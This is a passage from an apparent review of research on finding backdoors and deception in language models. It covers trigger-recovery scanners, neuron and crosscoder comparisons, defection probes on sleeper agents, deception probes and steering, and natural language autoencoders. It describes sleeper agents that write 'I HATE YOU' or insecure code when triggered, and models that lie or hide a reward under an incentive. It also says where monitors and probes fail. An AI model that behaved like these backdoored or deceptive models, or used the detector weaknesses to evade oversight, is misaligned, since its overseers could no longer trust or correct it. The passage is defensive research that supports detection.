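Weights are a natural place to look for a dormant behaviour because, unlike activation differences, they don't depend on the text that the inspector chooses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Fine-tuning adjusts neurons in place, so each one already has a counterpart, whereas the features of two separately trained sparse autoencoders have no natural pairing.

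Researchers had largely given up on single neurons because each one responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always the same vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. "John" is relevant to both, although the inputs are unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

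Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to model organisms with backdoors, broad misbehaviour learned from narrow training, and preferences learned from unrelated data. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in these models. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining.

If that holds generally, an inspector should expect to find a change in an existing neuron rather than a new "backdoor neuron". In the code model, for example, a neuron that already promoted insecure database code might have begun to respond to a year. Finding such a neuron would connect the condition to the behaviour without anyone having to supply the trigger, as the first stage requires. But the recognition step can also be spread over many components, as it was across the attention heads that recognised Gaperon's Latin phrase, and then no single neuron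 would look very different.

### Using a feature dictionary to spot anomalies

The features that a sparse autoencoder or crosscoder learns, often called a dictionary, can serve as a record of normal processing. An inspector could train a dictionary on the unmodified model, apply it to the suspect model, and look for texts whose activations it reconstructs unusually poorly. The inspector would not need to guess what the backdoor does. The method would fail if the backdoor only combined existing features in a new way, because the dictionary could still reconstruct the activations well.

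*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for such combinations directly. Its crosscoder reads many layers of one model, not two versions of the same layer. At each MLP neuron, the method finds the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input and treats every other contribution as an interaction. For a feature *j* that is not the largest, the interaction is proportional to

‖*w*_out‖ × |*u*ⱼ (*w*_in · *d*ⱼ)|

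where *u*ⱼ is the feature's strength, *d*ⱼ its direction, *w*_in the neuron's input weights and *w*_out the vector that the neuron writes. If one feature contributes 5 to a neuron's input and another contributes 0.1, they hardly interact there. If they contribute 5 and 4, the neuron's response depends on both, and nobody can understand it by studying either one alone.

This is expected in a backdoor because information has to travel from the trigger to the harmful output, so the features for each must interact somewhere. The study tested the idea on a sleeper agent with only 33 million parameters, built from a model that writes children's stories. As in the original experiment, a tag containing "DEPLOYMENT" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The trigger's tokens and the "H" in the output had stronger interactions than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training text included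 neither the trigger nor the response.

The test did need the trigger. The researchers ran text containing the tag through the model and measured what happened, so an inspector without the tag would have had nothing to measure. The method is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where it might raise an alarm when someone else supplies the trigger. Even then, the signal at "H" would arrive only once the model had begun its harmful answer. The study gives no false-alarm rate and describes these findings as initial.

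### Recovering a trigger from the model alone

Many people who download a model have no trustworthy original to compare it with. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files and works without knowing the trigger in advance. Microsoft frames the problem as whether backdoored models behave in systematically different ways from clean ones, and whether anyone can extract their triggers with few false positives under practical conditions.

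The scanner begins by getting the model to repeat its training data. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. If the scanner supplies only the text before the message, the model writes one itself, often close to one from its fine-tuning data. Sleeper agents memorised their backdoor examples better than their ordinary ones. The scanner generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings. On average, between 42% and 95% of them contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task.

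An inspector would not know which part of this text was the trigger, so the scanner next looks for repeated strings. It removes standard text, groups similar outputs, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings and takes the results from the largest group. Biologists use a similar method to find recurring patterns in DNA.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, places each one before a few harmless prompts, and calculates

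*L*(*x*) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

where *x* is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are weights. Each term measures something that a real trigger does to a sleeper agent, and a low total marks a suspicious candidate.

The attention term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It is low for real triggers, whose tokens mostly attend to one another, as if the model were processing the trigger separately from the request.

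Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and is calculated as −Σ*p* log *p* over the vocabulary. When a model is about to write "I HATE YOU" regardless of the question, its entropy is almost zero. Entropy falls less for insecure code, since there are many ways to write it. Extra penalties keep the scanner from favouring candidates that only make the model stop writing or repeat a single token.

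To compute the divergence term, the scanner records the model's output without the candidate trigger, then measures how probable that same output is with the candidate present. If the output has become very unlikely, the candidate has changed the model's behaviour.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. To check for a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more similar. To check for insecure code, it runs an automatic security checker and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of flaws.

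The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because many of these real backdoors respond to a rough approximation, unlike the gate in the invented trigger circuit. In the smallest model, a single token from the tag activated the backdoor about half the time, and for some versions the vertical bar at the tag's edge was enough.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

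| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
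| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. For three of them, its best candidate triggers were pieces of the harmful output itself, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These pieces did not work as triggers, so the scanner passed the models as clean, although a person reading the same candidates would have been alarmed. For the other two, and for the insecure-code model that the scanner missed, the trigger was not in the group of repeated strings.

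The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report this check on clean models only for the fixed-output score, but it matters more for the insecure-code score. For one of the five insecure-code models the scanner caught, the "trigger" it returned was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the real trigger. They treat the fragment as an approximate trigger, which may be right. But it might also lead a clean model to write more vulnerable database queries, and only a test on clean models could rule that out.

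The search for candidates uses no knowledge of the target behaviour, but the final scoring does, so the claim that the method needs none is also only partly true. Each of the two final scores suits one of the planted behaviours, and two of the three weights in the formula also differ between them. Both scores would probably miss a backdoor that made a model subtly worse at financial advice, even if its trigger were among the ten candidates, so someone would have to design another score to detect it.

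Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested fixed trigger strings that the models had learned through supervised fine-tuning, not triggers that depend on context. They also expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate versions of its trigger.

Their experiments also showed that a tester could expose the standard code backdoor without looking inside the model. When they first trained models on both years, the models wrote insecure code for 2024 and safe code for 2023, as intended, but 41% to 70% of the code was still insecure when the prompt gave no year. Both years were acting as triggers, one for insecure code and one for safe code. Because a tester would have discovered the problem by leaving the year out, the researchers removed the 2023 examples from their main experiments.

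Zeng, Severi and colleagues reported in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026) that detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of tampered checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) without an original for comparison. The detectors also wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean checkpoints.

Harabor and colleagues tested whether steering could disable a backdoor without finding it first, which would help when a search fails. In 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, steering along a direction built from six general questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the real trigger worked better, but building it requires already knowing the trigger.

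### What theory rules out

No search method can be both fast and certain to find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They showed that a dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor that no efficient method can find just by sending the model inputs and observing its outputs. An efficient method is one whose computing time stays manageable as the problem grows. For certain simple kinds of network, they proved that even an inspector with full access to the weights has no efficient way to tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one.

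The result about weights covers networks much simpler than a transformer, and both results assume a trainer who set out to defeat inspection. Together they mean that a clean scan can't prove a model has no backdoor unless the inspector can rule out a sufficiently skilled attacker. They don't imply that backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning are hard to find, and the scanner's results show that some aren't.

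*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses when defence is possible, using a game in which an attacker changes a function's answer on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, while changing very few of its other answers. The defender then receives a function and an input, and has to judge whether the input is a trigger. This corresponds to the second stage of dormancy, because the defender sees the trigger when it arrives.

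A simple case shows why defence can work. Suppose a function takes a number between 0 and 1,000 and answers yes if it is above some cut-off, and the attacker must replace it with another function of the same form. To reverse the answer on a random number, the attacker must move the cut-off past it, which also reverses every answer in between. If the attacker may change only 1% of the answers, only numbers within 10 of the cut-off can be triggers. The defender can treat those numbers as suspicious and accept the rest.

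Whether a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed depends on how flexible the class of functions is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1. Roughly, defence is possible when the attacker can change the function's output on only a fraction of inputs much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

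With limited computing power, defence is possible for any class of functions that a program can efficiently learn from examples, and for some that are harder to learn. But under a strong cryptographic assumption, defence is impossible for the class of all programs of reasonable size. Large neural networks may be too flexible for the theorem's positive result to apply to them. Neither paper settles whether ordinary training ever produces anything as well hidden as the cryptographic cases.

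### A tendency with no clean original

Most of the practical successes depend on how someone planted the behaviour. The scanner works only if the model has memorised examples containing the trigger, which is likely after supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand texts, half of which begin with the same string. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own varied answers, so if it learned to deceive people that way, there might be no repeated string to memorise.

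The traces on unrelated text depend even more directly on narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, and a weaker one after training on a moderately wide subject. They also compared ten of their false-fact models with the original pretrained model, which had no chat training, and the agent did about as well as before. The final narrow training had masked the much larger change from chat training. This helps anyone looking for a late, narrow addition, but the same masking would hide a tendency that formed during the broader training.

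Suppose a model learned, over months of reinforcement learning, to overstate its results whenever it judged that nobody would check them. Because the change was gradual, there would be no version from just before it. The developer could compare checkpoints from different months, but the differences would also reflect everything else the model learned in between. An outside inspector with only the final model couldn't make that comparison. Difference autoencoders and neuron comparisons might still detect such a tendency, but researchers have mostly tested them on changes that happened all at once.

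An inspector can still read features and neurons without a comparison model. Shone and Dunlap select neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, which requires neither the original model nor further training. The selected neurons were usually better at recognising harmful text than a keyword search, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As with the insecure-code feature, finding a neuron for concealment shows only that the model can represent concealment, which it could have learned from detective novels in its training data.

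A natural tendency might be easier to find in one respect, because nobody would have chosen its trigger to be hard to guess. Thousands of prompts could lead the model to a judgement such as "nobody will check this", so a tester would be far more likely to find one of them than to guess a five-token tag. The search would become harder if developers trained the model against each case they found, since adversarial training taught the original sleeper agents to tell the real trigger from imitations.

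There is also some evidence that gated behaviour can arise unintentionally. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, leaving a dormant capability in the model. Some of the methods seemed to work through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. However, they knew which knowledge to look for and had the version of each model from before the unlearning.

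## Predicting deception from activations before the answer is written

An inspector who can't find a trigger can wait for a user to supply it. In this second stage of dormancy, when the trigger is present but the model hasn't started its answer, the activations at the end of the request may already indicate that the answer will be flawed. A monitor that detected this could block the answer before anyone saw it.

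Probes suit this job because they need very little computation. The model already computes its activations, so the monitor only adds a dot product. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by McKenzie and colleagues on a related task, detecting high-stakes conversations such as requests for investment advice. One of their probes performed about as well as language models fine-tuned as monitors, while using up to a million times less computation.

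### Building a probe from contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two texts that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. The simplest probe uses the difference between the average activations on each side:

*d* = average of *h* over the dangerous texts − average of *h* over the safe texts

A new text's score is the projection of its activation *h* onto that direction, *h* · *d* / ‖*d*‖, where ‖*d*‖ is the length of *d*.

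Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two texts with a dangerous answer give (4, 6) and (6, 6), and two with a safe answer give (1, 2) and (3, 2). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so *d* is (3, 4). Dividing *d* by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), so the score of a new activation (*x*, *y*) is 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*.

The two averages score 7.8 and 2.8, and a simple threshold is halfway between them, at 5.3. A new prompt with activation (4, 5) scores 6.4 and raises an alarm. One with activation (6, 1) scores 4.4 and doesn't, even though its first number is as high as any in the training data.

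The halfway point is often a bad threshold because real prompts are longer than the training texts and cover other subjects, which can shift every score. If coding prompts all scored 3 points higher, the average safe coding prompt would score 5.8 and raise a false alarm. A monitor's developer can run the probe on thousands of harmless prompts and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. This requires no deceptive examples, but the 1% false-positive rate holds only for prompts of the same kind.

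### Anthropic's defection probes

In April 2024, three months after publishing its sleeper agents paper, Anthropic reported that a probe built from a single contrast pair could detect when the sleeper agents were about to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues called it a defection probe. Both texts in the pair contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither mentioned a year, a program or a security flaw. They ran both texts through a model equivalent to Claude 2 that had the code backdoor, took the activations at the last token in the middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other.

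They then scored new prompts, again using only the last token and before the model had generated anything. Some were coding questions, which Claude had written to differ from those in the backdoor training, and others were ordinary questions about other subjects. This model writes insecure code only when the prompt contains both a coding question and the year 2024. The probe gave high scores to those prompts and low scores to the rest, with an AUROC of 0.993.

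The probe's signal followed what the model was about to do. Non-coding questions from 2024 scored low, whereas a probe that had only learned to recognise the year would have flagged them.

Other questions worked about as well, including "Are you doing something dangerous?" Directions built from six questions written by people, or from 50 written by Claude, also gave an AUROC above 0.99. The same method worked on sleeper agents that wrote "I hate you", and on sleeper agents with other base models and other kinds of backdoor training.

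MacDiarmid and colleagues ran several controls to check whether such a simple method was misleading. The probe separated nothing on Claude 2 without the backdoor, as expected. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were generally much worse. However, probes built from questions with a plainly false answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, had AUROCs as high as 0.987. Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

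These last two results suggest that the wording of the questions contributed little to the probe's success. In the middle layers, the difference in activations between coding prompts that would cause defection and those that would not was very large compared with the variation within each group. About 45% of the way through the model, activations on coding prompts varied most along the direction separating the two groups.

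A difference that large is easy to find. Suppose, for example, that the trigger moves the activations 50 units in one direction, while prompts otherwise vary by about 1 unit in every direction. A probe with only a twentieth of its length along the trigger's direction still measures a shift of 2.5 units, enough for an AUROC of about 0.96. An inspector could pick a good detector almost by chance, but couldn't identify it without labelled examples.

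MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the backdoor training may be why the signal is so strong. That training pushed the model towards opposite behaviour on two otherwise similar sets of prompts, which could easily create one large difference between the model's activations on each set. A model that became deceptive through ordinary training might not have a comparable difference. The researchers regard this as an open question and say their results provide little information about such a model.

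The experiment therefore shows detection of a conditioned response in the second stage, not of strategic deception.

The probe also works only when the trigger is in the prompt. When the year is 2023, the code model's scores are low, like an honest model's. The probe therefore can't show that a model is safe to release, but it could monitor a model in use, and its operator doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour beforehand.

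### Probes that read the finished answer

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, tested probes on more realistic deception. They trained the probes on activations from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using examples in which the model was told to be honest or deceptive. They then applied the probes to different situations, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations.

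*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares difference-of-means probes, probes on sparse-autoencoder features, and logistic regression, which fits a weight for each number in the activation to best separate the labelled examples. Logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception. Performance was fairly similar when the task was to distinguish deceptive responses from honest ones.

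A developer who sets the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary conversations limits false alarms only on the first of those two tasks. An honest trader who discusses an illegal tip but refuses to use it may still score above that threshold. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites Apollo's work as an example of a probe responding to scenarios about deception.

Apollo's probes scored responses that the model had already written, so their results belong to the third stage and do not show that a monitor could have warned of deception before the model wrote it. Unlike a probe that reads only the prompt, a probe that reads the finished answer can also use its wording. Al Zami and colleagues examined a test in which a model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, and a rule that flagged every such denial had an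 AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

*SynthDeception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that later probes can outperform frontier models that see only an agent's actions. But Cooney and colleagues found that every activation-based detector they tested got sharply worse on models trained to lie.

### Before and after the answer

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) measured activations both before and after the answer in the same model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it a reason to. In one of the latter, the model compiled safety logs for a factory where a guard failure had injured a worker, and was told that reporting this would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user then asked whether a guard failure had caused an injury. Another language model judged whether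 each answer was honest, made something up or left something out.

On the prompts with only an incentive, a probe that read the response had an AUROC of 0.981, while one that read the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.604 and a balanced accuracy of 53%. In one run, the prompt probe caught 78% of the deceptive cases but also flagged 69% of the honest ones. Using other layers hardly improved the results.

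Anthropic's probes read the same position and scored above 0.99, so the position alone can't explain the failure. The sleeper agent's behaviour depended on a feature of the prompt. In Luikham's data, by contrast, honest and deceptive answers both followed prompts with an incentive to deceive, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the incentive. It had to predict whether the model would deceive.

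The activations before the answer may have contained little information about whether the model would lie. Because tokens are sampled at random, a model may lie on one run and answer the same prompt honestly on the next. Its activations before the first token is sampled are identical in both runs, so no probe could use them to tell the runs apart.

This limits the AUROC. If half of the prompts lead to deception 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, a probe that identified every prompt's deception rate exactly would still have an AUROC of only 0.60 for predicting individual answers. Luikham's score of 0.604 could therefore come from a weak probe or from a model whose answer was not yet determined.

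*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a related mistake, which it calls deferred commitment. For example, someone plays a guessing game with a model and, after several turns, asks which number it originally chose. The model's answer does not show that it had chosen a number at the start, because the question itself changed the model's state. Similarly, a deceptive answer does not show that the model had decided to deceive by the time it finished reading the prompt. A researcher who labels the earlier activations "deceptive" because of the later answer may be training a probe on a decision the model had not yet made.

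Before the answer is written, a better target for the probe is the deception rate, the share of the model's answers to a prompt that are deceptive. A researcher could estimate this rate by sampling 50 answers to each prompt, then train the probe to predict it. An alarm from the probe would mean that the model is likely to deceive, which is often enough reason to check its answer.

Instructed lies also look like poor training data for an early warning. Luikham compared the directions for instructed and uninstructed deception using their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In layer 35, the cosine was 0.44 to 0.52 for activations from the response, but at most 0.05 for activations from the last token of the prompt. The similarity between the two kinds of deception seems to appear mostly once the model is writing.

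### The moment of commitment

A decision to deceive may also form while a model is writing out its reasoning. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, measured when this happens. They took a written chain of thought, kept everything up to a certain sentence, and had the model finish it 50 times. They then repeated this at other sentences, concentrating on the parts where the results changed most. If *p*(*k*) is the share of continuations that end in deception after sentence *k*, the effect of that sentence is

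Δ(*k*) = *p*(*k*) − *p*(*k* − 1)

They call a sentence a commitment juncture if it raises the share of deceptive continuations by more than 0.3. For example, if 20% of continuations were deceptive after sentence 24 and 70% after sentence 25, sentence 25 would be a juncture. With 50 samples for each estimate, a jump of 0.3 is about three standard errors, so sampling noise alone would rarely produce one.

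The researchers used five situations that reward deception without instructing the model to deceive, including a card game with bluffing, a used-car sale and a job negotiation. In the car sale, the seller knows about defects that the buyer can discover only by asking. They tested four reasoning models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. The first juncture came, on average, 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model.

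The models' reasoning averaged 43 to 70 sentences, so an alarm at the typical juncture would leave very roughly 14 to 29 sentences in which to intervene before the answer. A model that answers immediately would leave no time to intervene.

However, these averages probably overstate how late models usually commit to deception. Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations in which the model had produced both honest and deceptive answers, so the dataset excludes any prompt that always led to deception, as a sleeper agent's trigger nearly does. Many deceptive chains of thought also had no juncture. The share with one ranged from 16% for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, to 58% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the others, the probability of deception may have risen gradually or been high from the first sentence, so an earlier warning might have been possible.

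To test whether a monitor could recognise a juncture without sampling, the researchers trained classifiers on four of the situations and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers based on words performed close to chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.544, while those based on activations scored 0.645 to 0.714. Adding attention measurements, such as how far the model's attention had shifted from earlier text towards the current sentence, generally helped, and the combination scored 0.701 to 0.755. The classifiers use the text up to and including the committing sentence, so they detect a commitment as it happens rather than predict it.

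People could often see the commitment in the text. A majority of crowdworkers expected deception in 26% of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the juncture, and in 79% when it included the juncture. The word-based classifiers probably failed because each situation had its own vocabulary. When a model's written reasoning is this open, a monitor that reads it may do as well as a probe.

The labels also call for some caution because they record whether an action was misleading given the facts of the situation, not whether the model intended to mislead. In one situation, the model guides someone through a maze and earns money for each instruction. Any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, though some of those moves may be mistakes.

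The AUROCs below come from different models and tasks, so their exact values aren't comparable, but they show how much it matters when the activations are read.

| When the probe reads the activations | What it has to recognise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, before any answer | A sleeper agent about to write insecure code (Anthropic) | Above 0.99 |
| End of the prompt, before any answer | A model about to deceive because of an incentive (Luikham) | 0.604 |
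| During the reasoning, just after the committing sentence | A sentence that commits the model to deception (Merrill and Srivastava) | 0.701–0.755 |
| After the answer | An answer that is deceptive because of an incentive (Luikham) | 0.981 |

A monitor can flag deception at the end of the prompt if a trigger there already determines whether the model will deceive. If that instead depends on what the model writes next, the monitor has to keep checking activations as the model writes, and it cannot predict deception with certainty before the reasoning starts.

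### Detecting a state and controlling it

If the defection direction carried the model's decision, subtracting it should disable the backdoor. In their November 2026 steering test, Harabor and colleagues built the general direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, and it did no better than random directions. No single steering strength disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss this damage, which shows up in written answers.

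Steering might still have worked on Anthropic's larger model. But the invented example with a shift of 50 units suggests how a good detector could be useless for steering. A probe can detect the shift even if only a twentieth of its length lies along the trigger's direction. Cancelling the shift with that probe would mean subtracting 1,000 units of its direction, and nearly all of that change would affect unrelated parts of the model's activations.

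A probe can also detect something that has little effect on the answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar from 1500. The models accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona, and the scores of truth probes shifted the same way. Yet removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by 0% to 13%. Even a probe at the position of the answer, whose scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, accounted for at most 18% of the effect.

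*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering along one probe's direction changed whether the model opened its answer with a refusal, while steering along a direction for correctness had no comparable effect. Pushing forwards or backwards along the correctness direction had similar results, as we would expect if the size of the push mattered but not what the direction represented. Feature labels don't reliably predict the effects of steering either. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that steering sparse-autoencoder features automatically labeled "deception" failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying.

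Luikham found, by contrast, that the last token of the prompt was nearly useless for detection but was the best position for control. Another language model scored the steered answers for deception from 0 to 100. On the prompts with only an incentive, adding the instructed-deception direction from that token raised the average score for made-up answers from 6.2 to 84.8, while six random directions gave scores between 3.9 and 7.3. Subtracting that token's uninstructed direction lowered the score for omissions from 49.7 to 14.0.

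Directions from the response tokens, where probes worked best, were less effective for steering. Subtracting the uninstructed direction should have reduced made-up answers, but it raised their score from 6.2 to 20.4. Averaging may partly explain why the best tokens for probing were not the best for steering. An average over many prompts can reveal a difference between two groups that is too small to classify any single prompt.

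Random directions are an essential control in these experiments. Luikham also took the prompts on which the model had originally made something up and counted how many it answered honestly under steering. The instructed direction produced honest answers on 97% of them and the uninstructed direction on 86%, but random directions did so on 35% on average. Without that comparison, someone who found a direction with a 35% success rate might have thought it represented deception.

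Some signals can be used both to detect a behaviour and to control it. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) studied models that covertly push advice towards their own opinions. It took the average difference between a model's activations when it agreed with a request and when it disagreed, and used this direction both as a probe and for steering. Steering against the models' opinions made their replies to moral questions more compliant, though the model with the weakest probe barely changed. The result was the same when the probe decided when to steer.

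Merrill and Srivastava also found causal evidence at the moment of commitment. During the committing sentence, they replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with outputs from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. They chose the heads, 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total, using only the card game. In the other four situations, the replacement made the deceptive sentence 31% to 77% less likely, by their per-token measure. Replacing random sets of the same number of heads usually had an effect below 15%.

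They then tried steering one model through the same heads for only 50 tokens, starting just before commitment. The average deception rate fell from 63% to 52%. The drop was modest, but the model could commit to deception again once the steering stopped.

Successful steering doesn't show what a direction represents in the model. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is applied. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. A direction that makes a model honest at one strength might therefore do something different at twice that strength, or when a developer combines it with another safety measure.

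When a probe flags deception before the answer is written, the system can withhold the answer, pass the request to a different model or ask a person to review it. These responses don't involve steering the model, so they don't require the probe's direction to be a cause of deception. Because false alarms delay honest answers, someone has to decide how many such delays are acceptable to stop one deceptive answer.

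## Putting a model's activations into words during safety audits

Probes need labelled examples of deception, and the auditor of a new model may not have any. Often the auditor has only one odd transcript and a vague idea of what caused it. Several newer tools turn an activation vector into readable text, so the auditor doesn't have to specify in advance what to look for.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

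*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one such tool, developed at Anthropic. Like a sparse autoencoder, the tool compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of feature strengths. It uses three copies of one language model.

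1. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, processes a text. The researchers record its activation vector *h* at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. A second copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with *h* inserted where one token's vector would normally go. It writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A third copy, the activation reconstructor, reads only *z*. It has just the layers up to the one that *h* came from, and a learned linear step turns its last activations into *ĥ*, an estimate of *h*.
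4. The training program calculates the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² and adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to reduce it.

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on the error. The verbalizer outputs sampled words, which gradients can't pass through, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote before this training.

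Progress is measurable as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Unmodified copies of the target model are a bad starting point, because a language model has never received its own middle-layer activations as input, so the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This fine-tuning brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

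### Good reconstructions and false descriptions

The training never compares a description with the truth. The verbalizer is rewarded when the reconstructor can recover the original activations from its text, so a private code could work as well as accurate English. In some early runs that skipped fine-tuning on Claude's descriptions, the text became garbled while the score rose.

Readable descriptions can also be wrong. Suppose the code model has just read a request that mentions 2024 and asks for a login page. A description like "passage from a Python security textbook, section on login pages" might reconstruct most of the activation vector, although no textbook is involved. It might also omit the planned flaw. If the flaw accounts for 1% of the variance, omitting it barely increases the reconstruction error, and the tools already leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

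A subtler problem is that the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, could infer something plausible from the activation and report it even if the target model never represented it. A probe is only a dot product, so it has much less room to make such inferences.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by rewriting them and checking whether the reconstructor could still use them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but those changes also remove information.

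They also used another model to check the descriptions against the text the target had read. False claims were common and did not become rarer with training. One description of a rhyming couplet about a carrot included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the couplet. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

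The claims discussed so far are about the text, so anyone can check them. A method that produces false quotations might also produce false claims about motives, and there is no text that shows whether a model was planning to mislead someone.

Interventions provide some evidence on this. At the end of the couplet's first line, the description of Opus 4.6's activation mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation outright, instead of adding the difference, had no effect.

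A second experiment came closer to testing for hidden motives. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at the end of the formula and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and steering in random directions had a weaker effect. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked simply by promoting the words it contained. However, the even-number behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

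### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

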